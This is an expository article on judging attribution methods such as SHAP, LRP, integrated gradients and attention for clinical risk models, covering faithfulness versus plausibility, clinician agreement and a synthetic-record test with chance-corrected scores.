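# Judging explanations of clinical risk models without complete ground truth: grouping features by class, checking noisy features and combining attribution methods

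## Clinical risk models and the methods that explain them

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient will have some future event, such as an infection or a hospital readmission, from data already in the patient's record. An attribution method assigns each recorded item a number, its attribution, that measures how much the item moved one such estimate. Clinicians want these numbers because accurate models are often too complex to inspect directly. The numbers are hard to judge because no complete list of correct explanations exists for real patients. Clinicians disagree about causes, and risk factors differ from one person to the next and are not all known. Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022) proposed four partial checks in *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*. An evaluator can score explanations by class of event,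 check whether known noise ranks low, examine a few individual cases, or combine the popular attribution method SHAP with another one.

Risk prediction differs from diagnosis mainly in timing. Diagnostic models help detect a disease that is usually already present. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) defines risk models as concerning the near or distant future, so they depend on how a patient's history unfolds.

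### One patient and two kinds of model

In an invented example, a model estimates the probability that a 74-year-old woman leaving hospital will be readmitted within 30 days. Her record contains five events, where an event is one recorded item such as a diagnosis, procedure, drug or test code. In date order, they are heart failure, an eye examination, pneumonia, a diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid), and heart failure again. The model estimates her risk at 40%, compared with an average of 10% over all patients.

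How the model arrives at 40% depends on its type. XGBoost, a widely used program for building decision trees, needs an input of fixed length. Cheong and colleagues therefore gave it one column for every code in the dataset and entered the number of times that code occurs in the patient's record. The woman has a 2 under heart failure, a 1 under each of her three other codes, and a 0 under every code she lacks. A decision tree sorts patients by simple tests on these counts, such as whether there is more than one heart failure code, and assigns a number to each resulting group. XGBoost builds many small trees in sequence, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The counts leave out the order of events, but they include a zero for each absent code, so an explanation can attribute part of her risk to a code she does not have.

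A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, takes the events one at a time in their order. It carries forward a list of numbers, the cell state, which serves as its memory. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write the update at step *t* as

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the memory before the event, $z_t$ is new content that the network computes from the event and its own previous output, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The two gates, $i_t$ and $f_t$, hold numbers between 0 and 1. The first sets how much new content enters the memory and the second how much old content stays. A third gate controls what part of the memory passes into the output at that step, and the network computes the risk from these outputs. If the woman's two heart failure codes had both come before the eye examination, an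 LSTM could give her a different risk, whereas XGBoost would see the same counts. Codes that are missing from her record never enter the LSTM at all.

A local explanation covers one patient's prediction, such as why the model gave this woman a risk of 40%. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many patients, such as which codes matter most for readmission. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give a simple local example. The average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%. Age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1, which accounts for the 5-point difference. They add that such figures describe associations the model has learned. A 4-point contribution from blood pressure does not show whether treating the blood pressure would lower the patient's real risk.

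Local attributions can also be combined into a global explanation. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to sum each input's SHAP values over all patients. Cheong and colleagues used absolute values. If the values kept their signs, a drug code that raised the predicted risk of half the patients by 3 points and lowered that of the other half by 3 would sum to zero, as if it had no effect on the predictions. Local and global importance can differ in other ways too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an input can matter greatly over the whole population but play no part in one patient's prediction, and vice versa.

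### Shapley values

SHAP is a family of methods that use a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced its name and general form. The formula dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a sum together should divide it. For a risk model, the players are the inputs, and the sum is the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction.

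The calculation needs a value function, written $v(S)$: a rule that states what the model would predict if only the inputs in the set $S$ were known. With $d$ inputs in all, collected in the set $N$, the Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when input $j$ joins the inputs already in $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$ when the inputs become known one by one in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that an input makes over all possible orders.

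To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the readmission model uses only whether the record contains a heart failure code and whether it contains a pneumonia code. A hundred reference patients represent the population.

| Heart failure | Pneumonia | Reference patients | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 70 | 5% |
| no | yes | 10 | 10% |
| yes | no | 10 | 15% |
| yes | yes | 10 | 40% |

The average prediction over the hundred is 10%, so $v$ is 10% when nothing is known about the woman. It is 40% when both codes are known. Let it be 20% when only her heart failure is known and 16% when only her pneumonia is known; both figures follow from one of the value functions below. The codes can be added in either order, and each order has weight one half. Heart failure raises the prediction by 10 points if it is added first (from 10% to 20%) and by 24 if it is added second (from 16% to 40%),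 so its Shapley value is the average, 17 points. Pneumonia raises the prediction by 6 points if it is added first and by 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 13. The two values add up to the 30 points between the average prediction and the woman's own. Much of that gap exists only because she has both conditions, and the averaging splits this joint effect between them.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole. Two inputs that always make the same difference must receive the same share, and an input that never changes $v$ must receive nothing. If one value function is the sum of two others, each input's share must be the sum of its shares under those two. Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from different requirements. One of these is consistency, which means that if the model changes so that an input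 contributes more, that input's attribution must not fall.

Computing exact Shapley values for a model with $d$ inputs requires evaluating $2^d$ sets of inputs. That is more than a million sets for 20 inputs, and a medical record can draw on a thousand codes. Software therefore evaluates only a sample of the sets or uses the model's structure to shorten the calculation. For tree models such as XGBoost, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in reasonable time.

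### What it means for an input to be absent

The formula does not specify the value function. A model with a pneumonia input cannot run when that input is missing, so someone has to decide how to compute its output when only the patient's heart failure is known, usually in one of two ways.

The interventional value function keeps the known inputs at the patient's values and replaces the absent ones with values from reference patients, whether or not the combination is a likely one:

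$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ are the patient's known values, and $X_{\bar S}$ are the other inputs, with values drawn from the reference patients. In the example, 20 of the 100 reference patients have pneumonia. With the woman's heart failure held fixed, the model predicts 40% in 20 cases and 15% in the other 80, which average to the 20% used above. The 16% for pneumonia is calculated the same way.

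The conditional value function infers the absent inputs from the present ones. It averages the prediction over patients who share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Of the 20 reference patients with heart failure, 10 also have pneumonia. Knowing that a patient has heart failure thus makes pneumonia more likely, and the expected prediction rises to 27.5%. When only the pneumonia is known, it is 25%. The Shapley values become 16.25 points for heart failure and 13.75 for pneumonia, which again add up to 30. The two value functions would agree if the conditions occurred independently.

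The contrast is sharper for an input that the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used data from 25,535 participants in a US health survey to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. Its four inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but still computed its attribution. This was zero under the interventional function, but under the conditional function (which they call observational) body mass index received credit and the shares of the four real inputs shrank. This happens because an unused input can still help to predict the used ones, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains. Learning someone's body mass index changes their expected waist circumference, and therefore the model's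 expected output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, but they also offered a shortcut, treating the inputs as independent, that amounts to using the interventional one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional function as the most common choice. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the interventional result equals the average of many comparisons with single reference patients. Compared with someone who has neither code, the woman's heart failure contributes 20 points and her pneumonia 15. Compared with someone who has only pneumonia, they contribute 30 and 0, and with someone who has only heart failure, 0 and 25. Compared with someone who has both codes, both contribute 0. The average of these comparisons, weighted by the 70, 10, 10 and 10 patients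 in the table, is 17 points for heart failure and 13 for pneumonia, as before. Cheong and colleagues used 300 training records as their reference group.

### Four other routes to an attribution

Layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and LIME share SHAP's additive form, which gives each input one number and adds the numbers together. Attention scores come from inside the model and do not have this form. The methods can assign different scores to the same patient's inputs, and their totals represent different quantities.

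Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a neural network's prediction by distributing the output score back through the layers to the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its score and divides it among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to that score. Each layer repeats this step until the relevance reaches the inputs. For example, if a unit has relevance 2 and received contributions of 3 and −1, the two lower units get relevances of 3 and −1. Evidence against the outcome therefore keeps its negative sign, and the total stays at 2.

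An LSTM needs one more rule because its gates multiply signals, whereas ordinary layers add them. Arras and colleagues favour a version that assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate controlling it, reasoning that gates regulate information but are not information themselves. The network represents each code as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the event's attribution is the sum of these numbers' relevances.

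LRP's attributions sum to the network's score, minus any part absorbed by the network's constant terms, known as biases, or by a small stabilising term that prevents division by numbers near zero. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) includes a setting that controls whether the biases' share is redistributed. The score is not a probability, because LRP starts from the output before any final softmax, the step that turns raw scores into probabilities, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* notes. For a network with a single output on the log-odds scale, where zero means a 50% risk, a risk of 40% corresponds to a score of about −0.41. The woman's relevances would therefore sum to slightly less than zero, although her risk is four times the average.

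Integrated gradients compares the patient with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest an embedding of zeros as the baseline for text, and the same choice is open for medical codes. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the patient's input $x$. Along the way it measures the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and it accumulates the results:

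$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 points on the line are enough. The gradient at the patient's position can mislead if the output has levelled off there. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at 1. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 1 gives the full rise. The attributions sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline. If the model gives the all-zero input a risk of 5%, the woman's attributions add up to 35 points, whereas SHAP's add up to 30.

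LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one prediction by fitting a simpler model around it, without looking inside the original model. For the woman, it would generate many altered versions of her record, such as one without the eye examination and another without the diuretic and the pneumonia, and obtain the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear formula to these predictions, giving more weight to versions close to the real record and usually capping the number of inputs. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME's coefficients and the formula's constant term together only approximate the prediction, because the original fitting procedure doesn't require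 an exact match. Lundberg and Lee showed that with one particular weighting of the altered records, and no penalty for complexity, the same kind of regression returns Shapley values, which do match the prediction exactly.

Some networks contain an attention component, which produces scores as a by-product of the prediction. In dot-product attention, the simplest variety, the network compares its internal state at each event with a query vector to get one number per event. It converts these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, then uses the weights to average the internal states before it computes the risk. In self-attention, each event is compared with all the others. Cheong and colleagues extracted the normalised weights for each patient and treated them as a local explanation. The woman's five events might have weights of 0.35, 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.25. These weights would still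 sum to 1 if her predicted risk were 2%, and because they are all positive, they cannot mark an event as protective.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be right in two senses. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, whether or not that makes medical sense, and plausible to the extent that it fits what clinicians would expect. Sarpong and Commey warn that comparing explanations with human annotations mixes the two, since an attribution can match the annotations perfectly while the model relies on something else.

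Faithfulness and plausibility differ most visibly when a model has learned something odd. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a risk model from 2015 that treated asthma as a sign of a lower risk of complications. Asthma patients typically received more aggressive care, which the model did not take into account. A faithful explanation of its predictions has to show asthma lowering the risk, which a clinician would find implausible. An explanation that showed asthma raising the risk would look sensible but misreport the model. Similarly, if the readmission model did add 8 points for the invented patient's eye examination, a faithful attribution would have to include them, even if they seemed implausible. A developer who calls an explanation "sound" may mean that it shows how the model reached 40%, while a physician may mean that heart failure and pneumonia are good reasons to expect this woman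 back in hospital.

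## Why no complete ground truth exists

The developer and the physician could both be right about the 40% estimate without knowing what would bring the woman back to hospital. Her case raises three questions: which inputs affected the model's output, which inputs a clinician would name as reasons for the risk, and, if she does return, what caused it. Each question needs different evidence, but an evaluation that scores explanations against a single list of correct inputs treats all three as the same question.

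In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM-based models to predict death from the records of 7,537 intensive care patients. To measure each input's effect on a prediction, they set inputs to zero one at a time and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. Patients with a prescription for a scopolamine patch had high risk scores. Doctors prescribe the patch to terminally ill patients to reduce secretions in the airways. The patch raised the model's predicted risk, but the terminal illness made death likely, and a clinician would probably name the illness as the reason. An attribution that ranks the patch highly is therefore faithful to the model but would be marked wrong against a list of causes of death.

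### Evidence for each question

An evaluator can test by experiment which inputs moved a model's output, because the model is a computer program. If the attributions are right, removing the top-ranked inputs should change the prediction more than removing others. The result depends on what replaces the removed inputs, and defining a value function requires the same choice. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, ran such tests on five neural networks that predict death, readmission or a long stay from 48 hours of intensive care data. For one network, STraTS, deleting the measurements that a method called Dynamask ranked highest changed the prediction by 0.252 on average, and no other method exceeded 0.100. When they instead replaced each measurement with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable,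 Dynamask's figure fell to 0.034, and two gradient-based methods scored about twice as high.

Only clinicians can say which inputs they would give as reasons for a prediction, and preferably several of them should do so before seeing the model's reasons. Their answers don't show which inputs the model used. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, the inputs that best predicted a patient's deterioration matched the vital signs that clinical collaborators considered important. But the models also relied on where a patient was admitted from and whether the admission was planned, which may matter less to a clinician than recent pathology results.

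The cause of an outcome is the hardest to establish. A randomised trial can show that treating heart failure lowers the readmission rate on average, but nobody can observe how one patient's month would have gone without the condition. The claim that heart failure caused a particular readmission therefore remains a judgement, even after it has happened.

A list of known risk factors is not enough to answer any of these questions fully. If heart failure is on the list, patients who have it return to hospital more often than similar patients who do not, but the model may still not have used it. The woman's physician might be more worried about her pneumonia, and she might return because of a fall.

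A severity score has similar limits. Yeo and colleagues compared attributions with SOFA, a standard score that grades organ failure using thresholds for measurements such as blood creatinine. They counted an explanation as more plausible if it gave higher importance to abnormal measurements. On this test, Dynamask's rankings for STraTS did no better than random ones, despite their success in the deletion test. The researchers describe agreement with SOFA as necessary but not sufficient for plausibility. Calling it necessary seems too strong. With their own method, they found that steady blood pressure and normal temperature lower the predicted risk of death, which is medically sensible, but SOFA gives normal readings a score of zero. An explanation that correctly treated those readings as important in a low-risk patient would therefore be rated less plausible.

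### What a list of risk factors leaves out

A known risk factor may have no effect in a particular patient, which makes scores ambiguous. When Cheong and colleagues predicted *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, from Medicare claims, many patients had only one known risk factor on record, and the explanation scored zero if the model's top-ranked input was something else. A zero could mean that the explanation missed the factor, that the model overlooked it, or that it played no part in that patient's risk.

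Unknown factors cause the opposite problem, because checking a model against a list of known factors makes every discovery look like an error. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* describes a model that used how often patients ate and whether they snacked, which standard scores for predicting remission typically leave out. Both inputs would count as errors if checked against one of those scores. They may be real influences, but an unfamiliar input can also reflect a chance pattern in the data. Yeo and colleagues found that one network's internal pattern for severe acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, also included a type of insulin. They say they do not know whether diabetic patients arrive with worse acidosis or the link exists only in the training data.

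Some causes never enter the record. Rongali and colleagues note that hospital records lack diagnoses and drugs that appear in insurance claims, and that their analysis could not account for deaths from accidents such as car crashes. Suppose the woman in the example stops taking her diuretic because she cannot afford it. No code records this, so no attribution can include it. Because Shapley values must add up to the total, SHAP would still divide all 30 points of her excess risk among the recorded inputs, and the explanation would not show that a cause was missing.

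### How far clinicians agree

If clinicians agreed closely on which inputs matter, their shared opinion could serve as ground truth for plausibility, at least. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater had answered at random but kept the same overall mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger panels.

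Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts gave the same answer to 75% of 40 questions about patients' records, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of the correct answers were "false", so chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement.

Yeo and colleagues report the lowest figures for explanations. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the prediction model's internal state as a few active patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern covers a few clinical variables over certain hours, and a language model labels it, for example, "acute kidney injury with oliguria" (low urine output). They asked whether these patterns made better explanations than integrated gradients, which scores individual measurements.

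The study used 50 intensive care stays, half with a high predicted risk of death and half with a low one. For each stay, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two short explanations, one based on the five most important patterns and the other on the 75 measurements that integrated gradients had ranked highest. The model had the patient's full table of values for both. Four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared the two texts without knowing which was which. They decided which one better identified clinical concepts and which would be more useful for choosing the next steps, with ties allowed. After locking in those answers, they saw the output of each method and judged which text reported its method's output more faithfully. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged the same pairs separately.

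| Criterion | Clinicians' majority: new method / integrated gradients / tie | Fleiss' kappa, four clinicians | Mean Cohen's kappa, clinician and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Usefulness for next steps | 23 / 9 / 18 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Faithfulness to the method's output | 4 / 4 / 42 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

The near-zero values in the third column therefore describe only human specialists. On clinical concepts, the published vote counts imply that two clinicians gave the same answer about 53% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. As a group, the clinicians clearly preferred the new method, but they did not agree on which patients it explained better.

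Yeo and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to the task. The same language model wrote both texts with the same medical knowledge, so they differed little in quality and many pairs were borderline. The ratings therefore depended on how readily a rater called a tie. On faithfulness, one clinician rated 45 of 50 pairs as ties and another rated none as ties. When neither of two clinicians called a tie on clinical concepts, they chose the same text 68% of the time.

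That last figure is weaker support than it looks. Of the 174 non-tied votes on clinical concepts, 134 went to the new method, and two people voting at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Ties explain part of the low kappa, but even with ties excluded, the clinicians agreed on individual patients little more often than chance would predict.

In the experiment, doctors chose between two fluent texts about the same patient, and nobody asked them to name the risk factors. Their choices therefore don't show that doctors disagree about medicine, or which method better reflects the prediction model. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model can write a convincing clinical account from almost any source. When they removed the labels from the patterns, GPT-4o preferred the new method's texts on clinical concepts in 24 cases and those from integrated gradients in 23,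 so most of the advantage had come from the labels.

Clinicians agree more when they rate separate inputs that differ widely in relevance. Rongali and colleagues asked four internists and a cardiologist to score inputs from 1 to 5 for clinical relevance, without showing them the model's ranking. For twelve inputs from one patient's record, which the researchers had picked from the top, middle and bottom of that ranking, the average correlation between two physicians was 0.71, with individual pairs ranging from 0.49 to 0.88. It is easier to agree on such a mixture than on a choice between two similar texts. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since two physicians' scores would correlate perfectly even if one scored every input a point lower than the other.

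One of the five physicians often disagreed with the rest, giving a 2 to encephalopathy (a disturbance of brain function) and to a lactulose enema, both of which all the others scored 4 or higher. Leaving that physician out raised the best model's average correlation with the panel from 0.58 to 0.68. The model and its explanations had not changed, so the increase came entirely from the change in the panel. When inputs were ranked over the whole population, the model's rankings correlated negatively with the physicians' ratings, at −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory tests. Rongali and colleagues suggest that this is because physicians rate severe diseases as highly relevant, but many of these diseases are rare and so contribute little to a total over all patients.

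Experts also agree more on questions with a definite answer. The myeloma experts reached kappas of 0.57 to 0.69 on the study's main set of questions. A further review of their disagreements found that 39% were interchangeable answers, 36% were clinically insignificant and only 8% were clinically significant. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether language models had answered medical questions correctly, with an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed less on how difficult the questions were, with a score of 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 0 also means chance agreement.

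The highest agreement figure, a kappa of 1.0, comes from the narrowest task. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, two evaluators checked 100 texts written by a language model, partly by comparing the risk factors in each text with the SHAP ranking. Both judged 99 texts correct and the same one wrong. If one evaluator had missed that error, they would still have agreed on 99% of the texts, but kappa would have been 0.

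The average rating of a panel is a steadier reference for judging quality than one expert's opinion. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists and three clinicians rated explanatory texts. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the texts), was at most 0.14 for a single pathologist and reached 0.44 for the average of all five. A panel's average can still hide a minority who may be right about a particular patient.

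### What clinicians ask for and what studies check

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of the explanations clinicians want. It draws on interviews with six intensive care and four emergency clinicians, half of them still in training, at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive care clinicians imagined receiving an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who seemed well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

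The clinicians saw an explanation as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which inputs had driven a prediction, both for the individual patient and for patients in general. They also wanted to see how certain the model was, what information it lacked, and which changes in the patient's condition had led to the prediction. They liked examples of similar past patients for diagnosis, but not when time was short. All ten said that whether they kept using a model would depend on how well it matched their own expectations and the patient's presentation.

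These requests cover both what moved the model's prediction and what a clinician would name, and the two can conflict. Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed judging explanations by whether they suit the clinical task, inform the next step, and change with the prediction but not with irrelevant details of the model's design. They add that highlighting age, even if it is an important input, is not useful when clinicians would take the same action for patients of any age. By that standard, a good explanation may leave out something that moved the prediction. The interviews were exploratory, and most participants already knew about machine learning in medicine.

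Seven years later, Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies of clinical risk prediction published between 2019 and 2024. SHAP with tree models was the most common choice for tabular health records. Only a minority of the studies reported validation that involved clinicians, and these were inconsistent in reporting whether raters agreed. Mesinovic and Zhu propose that every study should at least compare its explanations with existing medical knowledge and have experts review them. These minimum checks test only plausibility. Further tiers would measure the effect on clinicians' accuracy, speed and confidence, and then on use and outcomes in practice.

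Where clinicians do take part, the panels are usually small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 studies that tested explanations with users and found that the typical sample had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and diagnostic confidence, but they often added to mental workload and did not fit how clinicians reason. The measures also vary. Among the studies quoted in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), one reports kappa, another how much clinicians' decisions varied, and a third repeated four cases to check whether raters were paying attention.

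Many evaluations show clinicians an explanation and ask whether they approve. In the study of diabetes remission, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven questions and gave average scores between 3.6 and 4.6. The researchers call this preliminary. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff saw 18 images, each with a prediction and an explanation based on SHAP. On average, they agreed at least somewhat with 96.9% of the explanations. Neither result shows what the raters would have named unprompted. Average approval can also be high when raters disagree about individual items. In the study by Yeo and colleagues, four specialists scored 30 of the pattern labels from 1 to 5. Each gave an average above 4, but kappa between pairs of specialists was only 0.11 to 0.47.

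Mesinovic and colleagues recommend supplementing such reviews with tests on synthetic data, in which the researchers choose the factors that produce each outcome. The causes are therefore known, unlike in real records, although a model trained on the data may still rely on something else.

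## A test on artificial patient records and Medicare claims

Cheong and colleagues built artificial patient records in which they decided what drives the outcome, and scored explanations against those drivers. They then trained the same types of model on real Medicare claims, where they could compare the explanations only with a list of known risk factors. They proposed the four partial checks because the explanations of the claims models were difficult to judge.

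### How the artificial records work

Each artificial patient has a sequence of up to 30 events of 45 possible types. Ten types are adverse events, such as heart attacks, which raise the risk of a bad outcome. Ten "helper" types, such as pneumonia and sleep apnea, raise it somewhat less. Ten "unhelper" types, such as diuretics, lower it. The other 15 types, including foot pain and eye examinations, are noise and have no effect on the outcome. Each noise type makes up about 6% of all events and each of the other types less than 1%, so most of the data is noise.

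In the event-driven version of the data, the risk depends only on which informative events a record contains.

| Informative events in the record | Probability of the bad outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 adverse, 1 helper | 90% |
| 1 adverse, 2 helper | 80% |
| 1 adverse, 1 helper | 70% |
| 1 helper, 1 unhelper | 40% |
| 1 adverse, 2 unhelper | 30% |
| 1 helper, 2 unhelper | 20% |
| 2 unhelper | 10% |

A random draw with the listed probability then decides whether the patient has the outcome, so even a perfect model would make mistakes. The researchers generated 21,000 records for training, 7,000 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 7,000 for the final test.

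In the sequence-driven version, recent events count more. If $\Delta$ is the time since an event, the probability of the outcome is

$$P = \max\Bigl(0.1,\ \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_{\text{adverse}} e^{-a\Delta} + \sum_{\text{helper}} e^{-h\Delta} - \sum_{\text{unhelper}} e^{-u\Delta}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

with $0 < a < h < u < 1$. Every informative event starts with a weight of 1 that fades over time, and adverse events fade most slowly. The outer terms keep the probability between 10% and 100%.

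With invented constants of $a = 0.1$ and $u = 0.3$, a patient who had a heart attack five steps ago and received a diuretic one step ago has a sum of 0.61 − 0.74. This is below zero, so the risk is the minimum of 10%. If the two events are swapped, the sum is 0.90 − 0.22 and the risk is 68%. XGBoost cannot distinguish these patients because its only inputs are the event counts, which are the same for both.

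### Set similarity

Cheong and colleagues score a local explanation by set similarity, the share of a patient's N true drivers that appear among the explanation's N highest-ranked inputs. Suppose a record contains three drivers (a heart attack, pulmonary hypertension and sleep apnea) and 17 noise events. If the explanation's top three inputs are the heart attack, an eye examination and sleep apnea, the score is 2/3. The order and size of the attributions within the top three don't affect the score.

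The test differs between the two types of model. An LSTM receives only the events in the patient's record, so its explanation can include at most three true drivers. XGBoost has a column for each of the 45 event types, and the researchers counted all 30 informative types as true drivers for every patient. At least 27 of those 30 are events that the patient never had. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises a general objection, which applies here, that a global list of correct answers is unsuitable for judging local explanations because an input's contribution can vary from case to case.

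### Results on the artificial records

The researchers measured predictive accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data | Model | Training AUC | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-driven | XGBoost | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| Event-driven | LSTM | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
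| Sequence-driven | XGBoost | 0.897 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| Sequence-driven | LSTM | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.876 |

The models predicted about equally well when order was irrelevant, and the LSTM did better when it mattered. The explanations differed much more.

| Model and method | Mean set similarity, event-driven | Mean set similarity, sequence-driven |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.993 | 0.805 |
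| LSTM, LRP | 0.993 | 0.818 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.850 | 0.526 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.178 | 0.117 |

SHAP and LRP found nearly all of the LSTM's drivers in the event-driven data. Dot-product attention found few of them, and the importance it gave to each type of event was almost the same when averaged over all patients.

The global rankings showed a similar pattern. With the LSTM, both SHAP and LRP ranked noise clearly below the informative events, but LRP put adverse events first, while SHAP mixed adverse and unhelper events at the top. For XGBoost on the sequence-driven data, SHAP did not clearly separate helper events from noise, and in one patient's explanation it attributed importance to an eye examination. XGBoost's information gain, which measures how much splitting on an input improves the trees' fit, separated informative events from noise more clearly.

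### What a random ranking would score

Cheong and colleagues do not give a chance level for set similarity, and the calculation below is not theirs. Suppose that N of V inputs are true drivers and that an explanation ranks the inputs at random, with every order equally likely. Each driver then has a probability of N/V of landing in the top N. The expected number of drivers there is N × N/V, and dividing by N gives the expected score:

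$$\mathbb{E}[\text{set similarity}] = \frac{1}{N}\cdot N\cdot\frac{N}{V} = \frac{N}{V}$$

For XGBoost on the artificial data, this is 30/45, or 0.67. The score cannot fall below 0.5, because there are only 15 noise types and so at least 15 of the top 30 must be drivers. XGBoost's lowest score for any patient in the sequence-driven test was 0.533 (16 of 30), one event above the minimum.

The LSTM's chance level depends on the length of the record. If each event in the sequence has its own rank, the chance level with three drivers is 0.10 for 30 events and 0.20 for 15. Roughly 90% of all events are noise, so 0.10 is a reasonable overall figure.

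The same correction that turns raw agreement into kappa can put these scores on a common scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{set similarity} - N/V}{1 - N/V}$$

| Model and method | Assumed chance level | Corrected score, event-driven | Corrected score, sequence-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
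| LSTM, LRP | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Before the correction, XGBoost scored 0.723 on the sequence-driven data, close to the LSTM with SHAP at 0.805 and well above self-attention at 0.526. After the correction, XGBoost is far behind the LSTM with SHAP and also behind self-attention. Dot-product attention is barely better than chance. If the LSTM's chance level were 0.20 instead, its corrected score with SHAP would still be 0.76.

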